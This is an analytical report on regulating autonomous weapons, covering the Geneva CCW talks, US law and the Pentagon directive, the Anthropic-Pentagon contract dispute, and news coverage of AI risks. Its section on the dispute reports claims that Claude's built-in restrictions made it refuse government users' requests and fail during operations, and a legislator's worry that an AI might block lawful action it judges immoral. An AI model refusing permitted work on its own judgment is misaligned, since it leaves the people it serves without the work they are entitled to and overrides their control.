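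The argument from speed fits poorly with the accompanying US proposal for five more years of expert talks. In the UN transcript, American diplomats explain the need for time by listing questions the experts had not finished, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. They also suggest more sessions a year and subgroups for technical work.

Russia considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate said in September that the law of war fully applies to weapons that use AI, that Russia had seen no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States agrees that the law of war fully applies to these weapons, but was more willing to discuss specific measures for complying with it.

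The law of war already forbade indiscriminate attacks when governments banned landmines, so a specific ban can be useful even when a general rule exists. A specific ban is easier to apply and makes it easier to shame violators. But it works best when almost everyone agrees that the weapon does more harm than good, and governments do not agree on that for autonomous weapons.

### What armies want the weapons for

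Part of the military case for autonomous weapons is that a drone that can find and hit its target alone still works after its radio link fails. Both sides in Ukraine jam the signals people need to steer drones. Speed is another reason, because a crew facing dozens of missiles at once has no time to approve each shot. An army that gives up these abilities while its enemy keeps them could lose battles as a result.

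The American paper also claims that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them. This is plausible for a missile that breaks off after detecting that it has lost its target. Human Rights Watch warns of dangers including misidentified targets and attacks for which nobody can be held to account. Neither side has much evidence from fully autonomous attacks. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, but such use is not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

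In September, Singapore said it shared the aspiration for binding rules but warned that a premature treaty without the countries that make and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. This is the most serious argument for staying in the CCW, where those countries are present, but staying there also lets any one of them block a treaty.

### How one state can stop a decision

The parties to the CCW adopt a text by consensus if none of them objects when the chair asks. A state that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent. One objection blocks the text, and the other 127 parties cannot override it by voting, even if they all support the text.

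The rule applies to procedure as well as substance, so a state can use it to block the agenda or the admission of observers. It also favours states that want nothing to happen. A supporter of a treaty could block a weak text, just as Russia can block a strong one, but the talks may then end with no mandate, which does little harm to a state that opposes new rules.

In September Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, which allows a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, to call a conference on a new protocol. States adopted the original Convention by consensus and would have to adopt the protocol the same way, so Article 8 could lead to a conference but would probably not remove the veto.

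### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres, who had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, sent a video message urging the parties to negotiate one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Pope Leo XIV also supported regulation.

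Several plans were on offer:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year.
- Fifty states, led by Ireland, had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. Their plan was for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising The Guardian).
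- The chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol.
- Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding, according to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch.
- The United States wanted five more years of expert talks towards a non-binding agreement.

France and Germany appear under two of these plans, because a government can want negotiations without insisting on a treaty. The counts of supporters vary for the same reason. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that 130 countries favoured a binding agreement and that more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Midway through the conference it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a looser test.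 They would still make up about three-quarters of the parties to the Convention if all of them belong to it. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, put the opponents at about a dozen.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a writer at the pro-treaty group Lex International follows the main proposal through the rest of the week:

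| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
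| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. They objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the words Guterres had used, and both were dropped. Løvold's group wanted a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

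The parties adopted the decision before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding or whether it will ban any weapon. The group must again work by consensus.

According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that, like Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. States that share Russia's view can leave the objecting to Russia, so the public record may understate the opposition. But the United States did not get all it wanted either, since the group has two years instead of five.

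Supporters of a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Some of them had ruled out this kind of result in September, when Brazil called a simple extension of the talks unacceptable and Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the parties renewed the old mandate.

### Step forward or delay

Switzerland called the result a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" and a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had decided it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

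The text makes some progress, since the experts' task is now to write an instrument rather than elements of one. But the step is small because the US government, a leading opponent of a treaty, had already accepted that goal. Under the old mandate, it told Guterres that an instrument was the group's "ultimate goal".

The parties have also put off the hardest question, what kind of instrument to adopt, for the second time. They left it open in 2023, faced it almost unchanged in 2026, and will face it again in 2028, when the same veto will apply.

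### How landmines and cluster munitions got treaties

Campaigners often point to two earlier cases in which governments gave up on the CCW and made a treaty elsewhere. The parties tried to deal with landmines at a review conference in 1995 and 1996, but agreed only to tighten the existing protocol, which still allowed armies to use the mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, so they could reject the American amendments. On schedule, 122 states signed the treaty.

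Cluster munitions are weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. When a CCW review conference declined to start negotiating a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them agreed to complete a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. The CCW kept working on its own protocol, which the United States supported, until states rejected it in 2011. Many of them considered it weaker than the treaty they already had.

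The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both treaties. Supporters reply that the treaties still made the weapons disreputable. The United States, for example, stopped exporting landmines and for years used almost none. But the stigma has weakened. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty, and the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

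Autonomous weapons differ from landmines and cluster munitions in ways that make a separate treaty less promising:

- Landmines had obvious victims, while most of the evidence against autonomous weapons consists of predictions.
- By the 1990s many generals thought they could do without landmines. Today's armies expect to need more autonomy, not less.
- An inspector can recognise a landmine. Autonomy may be a matter of software, and the same drone could need a pilot one day and, after an update, attack without one the next.

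These differences weaken the case for a ban modelled on the landmine treaty, but not the case for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. Such a treaty could set standards for testing and human control that suppliers in the member states would have to meet.

Many governments still want to keep the talks in the CCW. In September South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums would deepen divisions. South Korea and India also opposed splitting the work, and Russia called discussion in other bodies counterproductive. Russia has an obvious interest in this position, because it would lose its veto in a forum that did not require consensus. Brazil considers the CCW the best path but says it cannot wait indefinitely.

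Governments could also adopt a treaty through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly days later, and states adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Those negotiators already had a complete treaty, whereas supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would have to start with a set of elements that they consider too weak. They also could not count on all 163 states that supported the October 2026 text to vote for a treaty, since several states that voted for the earlier resolutions helped to delay a binding mandate in Geneva.

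### Attention without a treaty

Regulators have spent a great deal of time on autonomous weapons. The expert group alone was in formal session for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and states had discussed the subject in Geneva for ten years before that. Unlike most AI risks, autonomous weapons have a permanent place in the diplomatic calendar, which may be why interest in them has not faded as Downs would expect. The experts meet whether or not the weapons are in the news, and they recommend more work in each report.

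Majority support has also mattered little under this rule. Most states at the group's first session in 2017 wanted a binding agreement, and most still did in 2026. In between, the campaign gained members and the technology moved from laboratories towards battlefields. The main thing that stayed the same was the need for Russia and the United States to agree. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing The Guardian, the CCW has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, so the problem is not specific to AI.

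Bachrach and Baratz's idea of nondecision-making fits only partly, because nobody kept this issue off the agenda. The veto did keep out any text that might bind a major power, often before anyone used it, because drafters chose wording that Russia would not object to.

Løvold argues that states serious about new rules must now pursue them elsewhere, and some campaigners think the talks serve as an excuse for delay. That may be true of the last few years, since the cluster-munition treaty took less than two years once its supporters had left the UN talks. But the talks have also produced work that a later treaty could use, including an agreed description of autonomous weapons and a shared principle that people must exercise judgement and control over them. The United States and Russia had not accepted a common description before 2026.

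## Autonomous weapons in national law

A legislature can restrict its own country's armed forces without the agreement of other governments, whereas any single government can block a binding rule on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva. The US Congress has an opportunity to impose such restrictions every year, when it passes a defence authorisation act that its armed services committees spend much of the year preparing. Congress has used these acts mainly to help the military acquire AI.

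### What Congress has enacted

Narayanan and Rathinam (2025) analysed 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, written for the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project. They used the same archive as the study of 684 federal documents. Most of the 147 laws came from defence authorisation acts and concern national security. As in that study, many are single sections of a larger act.

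Very few of these laws set requirements that an AI system must meet. Most order a study, fund research or training, bring officials and companies together, or call for more guidance. For example, the 2021 defence act let the military fund courses in AI and other technical subjects for cadets in schools, and required the Coast Guard to keep assessing whether uncrewed vessels could help with its missions. The 2024 act ordered a quick way to confirm that commercial products meet military needs. Narayanan and Rathinam count this as a type of evaluation, but its purpose is to get equipment to troops sooner.

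Some safety provisions are also about capability. Narayanan and Rathinam's examples include efforts to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously where GPS does not work. This could prevent a drone from crashing, but it could also help an army keep using its drones when an enemy jams its signals.

Harm to health or safety is among the most common harms mentioned in the laws from Congress, and some of those provisions concern the appropriate use of autonomous weapons. But fewer laws mention any risk or harm than propose ways to support AI, which helps explain why national security is the most common sector in the federal counts while weapons rank only tenth among the risks.

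The Pentagon plans a new command to bring the military's drone efforts together, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn, and it would begin operating by October 2027.

Some legislators elsewhere have concentrated on the risks. A committee of Britain's House of Lords spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and called its report *Proceed with Caution*, but the committee could only make recommendations.

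### Why civilian regulators are absent

States have passed nearly all US laws on companion chatbots, but they cannot regulate the armed forces. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the military and makes the president its commander-in-chief. A count of state laws would therefore include almost none on autonomous weapons, even if every state legislator were worried about them.

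States and cities can regulate their own police. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. That quick response suggests local politicians would take up the subject more often if they had authority over it.

Europe's two main legal texts on AI also leave out the military:

- Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
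- Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters of national defence. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has no authority over defence under its own founding statute.

The word "exclusively" limits the EU exemption. If a civilian police force later uses an army's image-recognition program, the Act applies to that use. The Commission can also regulate a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public, even if an army buys it too. But it cannot regulate how the army uses the model in a weapon.

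The AI Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This division is reasonable, since rules for consumer products would suit weapons poorly, but in practice it returns the question to forums such as the Geneva talks.

The EU restricts autonomous weapons through its budget. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people, though it can fund defences against them. Governments can still develop such weapons with their own money.

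### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons and to some weapons that need more human involvement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the requirements for a new autonomous weapon. Testers must check that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. If its software changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

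Senior officials must also approve the weapon twice:

| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

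The Pentagon's directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to an official explanation that Breaking Defense quoted when the directive was revised in 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a drone may satisfy the requirement even if the drone then selects its own targets. The US government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation.

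The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks it detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to tell whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected or are now selecting targets themselves.

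According to the same article, some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their operators choose to use them that way. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius, a drone that can find and track targets itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change in procedure could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon without any new hardware.

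Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Another weakness is that the directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, to keep up with rapid progress in AI. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

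### What Congress has asked for and what it has proposed

Congress has taken some interest in the directive, mainly by requiring the Pentagon to report on it. The table compares these requirements with bills that would restrict the use of AI.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2024, section 251 | Requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive | Law |
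| Defence act for 2025, section 1066 | Requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 | Law |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1061 | Requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review | Law |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (2023) | Would bar federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control | Lapsed |
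| AI Guardrails Act (2026) | Would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches, to carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, or for mass surveillance | Introduced |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (2026) | Would give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons | Introduced |
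| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (2026) | Would limit military AI in fully autonomous weapons, in nuclear deployment and in surveillance within the United States | Introduced |

The three 2026 bills come from Democratic senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. None appears to have become law.

Every measure Congress enacted requires the Pentagon to provide information, and none bans a weapon. Reports cost little and don't restrict the military, so members who disagree about autonomous weapons can all vote for them. A ban would require members to decide which weapons the country can do without, even though its rivals may be building them.

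Republican control of both chambers also hurts the 2026 bills' chances, because the bills at least implicitly criticise how a Republican administration runs the military. They would probably have the best chance of passing as amendments to a defence act, which Congress has to pass every year, although the committees that write it work closely with the Pentagon.

Few officials argue that a machine should decide to start a nuclear war, and the 2023 bill had a Republican co-sponsor in the House. Congress included a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but this is weaker than the funding ban that the bill proposed.

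### The limits that Anthropic sought

In 2026 a contract dispute brought the issue of autonomous weapons before American courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

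The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the negotiations broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

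Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes his view that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

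Hegseth formally designated the company in March under two laws. The Lawfare blog reports only one earlier known use of these laws, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. No American company is known to have received such a designation before.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or conducting mass domestic surveillance, the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). As of April, no frontier model, including Claude, was publicly known to be in use inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic and the Pentagon were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide on future uses.

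### The government's argument

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses of its product has a veto over military operations without having to answer for the result. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

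On this view, even without Anthropic's limits, the military would still be subject to the law of war, surveillance law and the Pentagon's own directive, and Congress could add to them. But companies could no longer add rules of their own.

The government also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum that the company could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war. He called the model a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later added that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, a call that could come too late in a fast-moving battle.

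In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court that Claude's built-in guardrails had made it "fail in real time" without the government knowing beforehand, according to an AFP report published on Space War.

The government's last argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. Michael complained that the company had used the press to pressure the Pentagon during private negotiations, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. The designation also covered contractors, because removing Claude from the Pentagon's computers alone would leave it in software that other companies supply.

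The argument about accountability is strong, because a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes, which makes them a poor substitute for law. But the argument does not justify every part of the government's response. Anthropic had accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, which would have ended any veto.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

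Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivering it, shut it down or see what the military types into it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

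Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Federal agencies later sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

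On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on supply chain security and found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He warned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. The court found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

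Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings disagree partly because the judges had different failures in mind. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, and the evidence showed that it could not. Katsas was concerned with limits that a company trains into a model before delivery, which could lead it to refuse an order in battle without any action by Anthropic. But every AI company trains its models to behave in certain ways, and testing might reveal unwanted refusals before a model goes into use. The military already tests each new version of Claude before approving it.

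Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the military and its contractors remain barred from using Claude.

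The dispute brought autonomous weapons into the news and two courts, but the judges had to decide questions about procurement and free speech, not whether the armed forces may use AI to choose whom to kill. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can still lawfully use another company's model in an autonomous weapon.

### How Congress responded

Members of Congress reacted within days. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported on a letter asking committees to summon Hegseth, request documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and require regular reports on AI in classified systems. The letter argued that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" by reports of the clash.

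Senior senators from both parties also wrote privately to Anthropic and the Pentagon, urging them to settle the matter, but the designation went ahead. Briefly's *Scoop* names Republicans Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell and Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who lead the Senate committees on the armed forces and defence spending. In April the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not legislated on the military's use of AI models or their reliability.

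On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to a news report carried in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was concerned about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.

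McGuire feared that a machine would refuse to kill after a human had decided it should, a worry that Katsas adopted five months later. Campaigners in Geneva have the opposite fear, that a machine will kill without human judgement. Both concerns are about human control, so one rule could in principle address them by requiring that a weapon neither attack nor refuse to attack against its commander's intentions. However, a legislator who cares mainly about refusals would remove restrictions from military AI, while one who cares mainly about unsupervised attacks would add them.

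The other members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornographic images, AI's energy use and whether humanity might be engineering its own destruction. One Republican asked how districts could attract AI companies. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that their constituents expected them, not the companies, to provide protection. The roundtable was less formal than a hearing, so a tally of hearings would probably miss it.

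### What secrecy hides

Members of Congress may be paying more attention to autonomous weapons than public records show. The armed services and intelligence committees can question officials in private. The yearly report on autonomous weapons goes to committees, which may also receive much of the detail behind a waiver of the directive's senior review. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it is using fully autonomous weapons. The senators' private letter about Anthropic became known only because somebody told the press.

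This objection is right about attention, since a count of public hearings will miss closed ones, but it is less convincing about law. Congress may have secretly restricted individual weapons, because it can attach secret instructions about particular programmes to its defence spending. But a general ban would be very difficult to keep secret, because thousands of officers, engineers and contractors would have to follow it. The public defence acts contain reporting requirements but no general ban.

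The reporting requirements are also recent. The Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, but Congress did not require notice of changes to it until the 2024 defence act, or a yearly report until the 2025 act. If the committees had been supervising these weapons closely in private for a decade, they would have had less need to require this information by law. They may have received some of it informally, though, and wanted to make sure they kept receiving it.

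Secrecy can also reduce the attention that autonomous weapons receive. When a chatbot harms a child, the parents can read the messages, sue and testify. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people in a classified operation, the public may never learn that software chose the target, and the victims' families may live abroad, with no representative in Congress. The few legislators who know about the failure may be unable to discuss it in public, which makes it hard to build support for a bill.

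## Whether news coverage and public concern lead regulators

The secrecy around autonomous weapons reduces regulators' attention only if regulators respond to news coverage or to voters who follow it. To show that they do, a researcher would have to find that coverage of a risk rose before bills and hearings on it did, and then rule out that something else, such as a lawsuit or a new product, caused both increases.

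### What the press covered before the chatbot lawsuits

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the AI risks that news outlets reported in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 40 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "chatbot", "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "autonomous weapon".

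The search returned 921,057 links. The researchers dropped press-release sites, aggregators and other unlisted sources, which left 178,172. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download only 31,252 of those articles. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise each harmful effect in a sentence, and sort the summaries into the seven broad domains of the MIT risk list. This gave them 36,793 summaries of harms from 12,385 articles.

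| Domain | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, inequality, energy use | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, abusive content | 20% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities | 19% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading answers | 19% |
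| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, hacked AI systems | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of autonomy | 9% |

The shares, calculated from the study's counts, add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. They also depend on which outlets the researchers could read. Almost two-thirds of the articles are American, and four business outlets (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC) published 30% of those, which may help explain why economic harms have the largest share.

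### Left- and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues compared the American articles by the political leaning of their outlets, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43% of the articles in right-leaning outlets and 36% of those in left-leaning ones. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 26% and 37%, respectively. Among the more heavily covered domains, the gap was widest for discrimination and toxicity, at 36% on the right and 25% on the left.

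Conservative outlets' stories in this domain included complaints that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, so their coverage does not show that they worried more about biased hiring software. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A legislator from either party could therefore say that voters were concerned about biased AI and mean something the other party would reject. President Trump used the conservative version of the complaint in his order against state AI laws, which treats Colorado's discrimination act as a threat to truthful output.

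Coverage of human-computer interaction also differed between left- and right-leaning outlets, but the researchers found no politicised language in it. Left-leaning outlets wrote about doctors who accept an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, and right-leaning ones about loneliness and the loss of human connection. The lack of politicised language fits the support that chatbot bills later received from both parties. It cannot be the whole explanation, because coverage of system safety was also free of such language, yet few states have passed frontier-model laws. The partisan samples are also small, with right-leaning outlets supplying roughly 460 articles, under 6% of the American total.

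### The least-reported domain got the most bills

News outlets in all six countries reported least on human-computer interaction, the domain that includes emotional dependence on chatbots. Yet chatbots were the largest category of state AI legislation in 2026. Discrimination and toxicity had received twice as much coverage as human-computer interaction, but broad bills against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared that year. If the amount of news decided what legislators took up, discrimination would probably have drawn more bills than chatbots.

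The test has a serious weakness because its sample ends in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. Most of the other lawsuits and the hearings in Congress came later, so legislators who drafted bills for 2026 had been reading very different news.

The domain is also a rough stand-in for companion chatbots. It covers doctors as well as lonely teenagers, and a chatbot that encouraged suicide might instead count as toxic content, because the MIT list includes harmful advice in that category. GPT-4o was least accurate on this domain, scoring 0.76 compared with an average of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match with the researchers' labels. The prompt in the study's appendix adds to the uncertainty because its 32 labels, which include "child harm", do not match the MIT list.

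*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a companion study by the same researchers, shows how much the results depend on the categories used. It covered 27 countries using the same database and period, but grouped mental and emotional harm, over-reliance and the loss of human creativity and contact as "cognitive risks". These appeared in 14.2% of the articles, compared with 7.2% for existential risks, such as human extinction, and about 25% for economic risks. GPT-4o was less accurate with these categories, but in both studies the harms most closely related to companion chatbots got much less coverage than economic ones.

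The comparison therefore shows that an issue does not need years of heavy news coverage before legislators act, but a sudden burst of stories could still be enough to prompt them.

### Chatbot incidents in 2025

Incident databases cover the later period. They collect reported cases of harm from AI, mostly from the press. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search two of them for cases in which chatbots were linked to suicide or self-harm:

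| Database | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |

The search of the OECD monitor covered only American incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and resulted in death, physical injury or psychological harm. The AI Incident Database is smaller than the monitor, partly because of how the two work. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Three of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries for 2025 are composites, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.

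Both databases show a steep rise in reported harm, which can grow because more people use chatbots or because more of the harm is reported. The same paper cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share of a year earlier. Growth of that size alone would not explain a sixfold or ninefold rise. Journalists had probably also begun to ask about chatbots when they covered a suicide, and lawyers to mention them in complaints.

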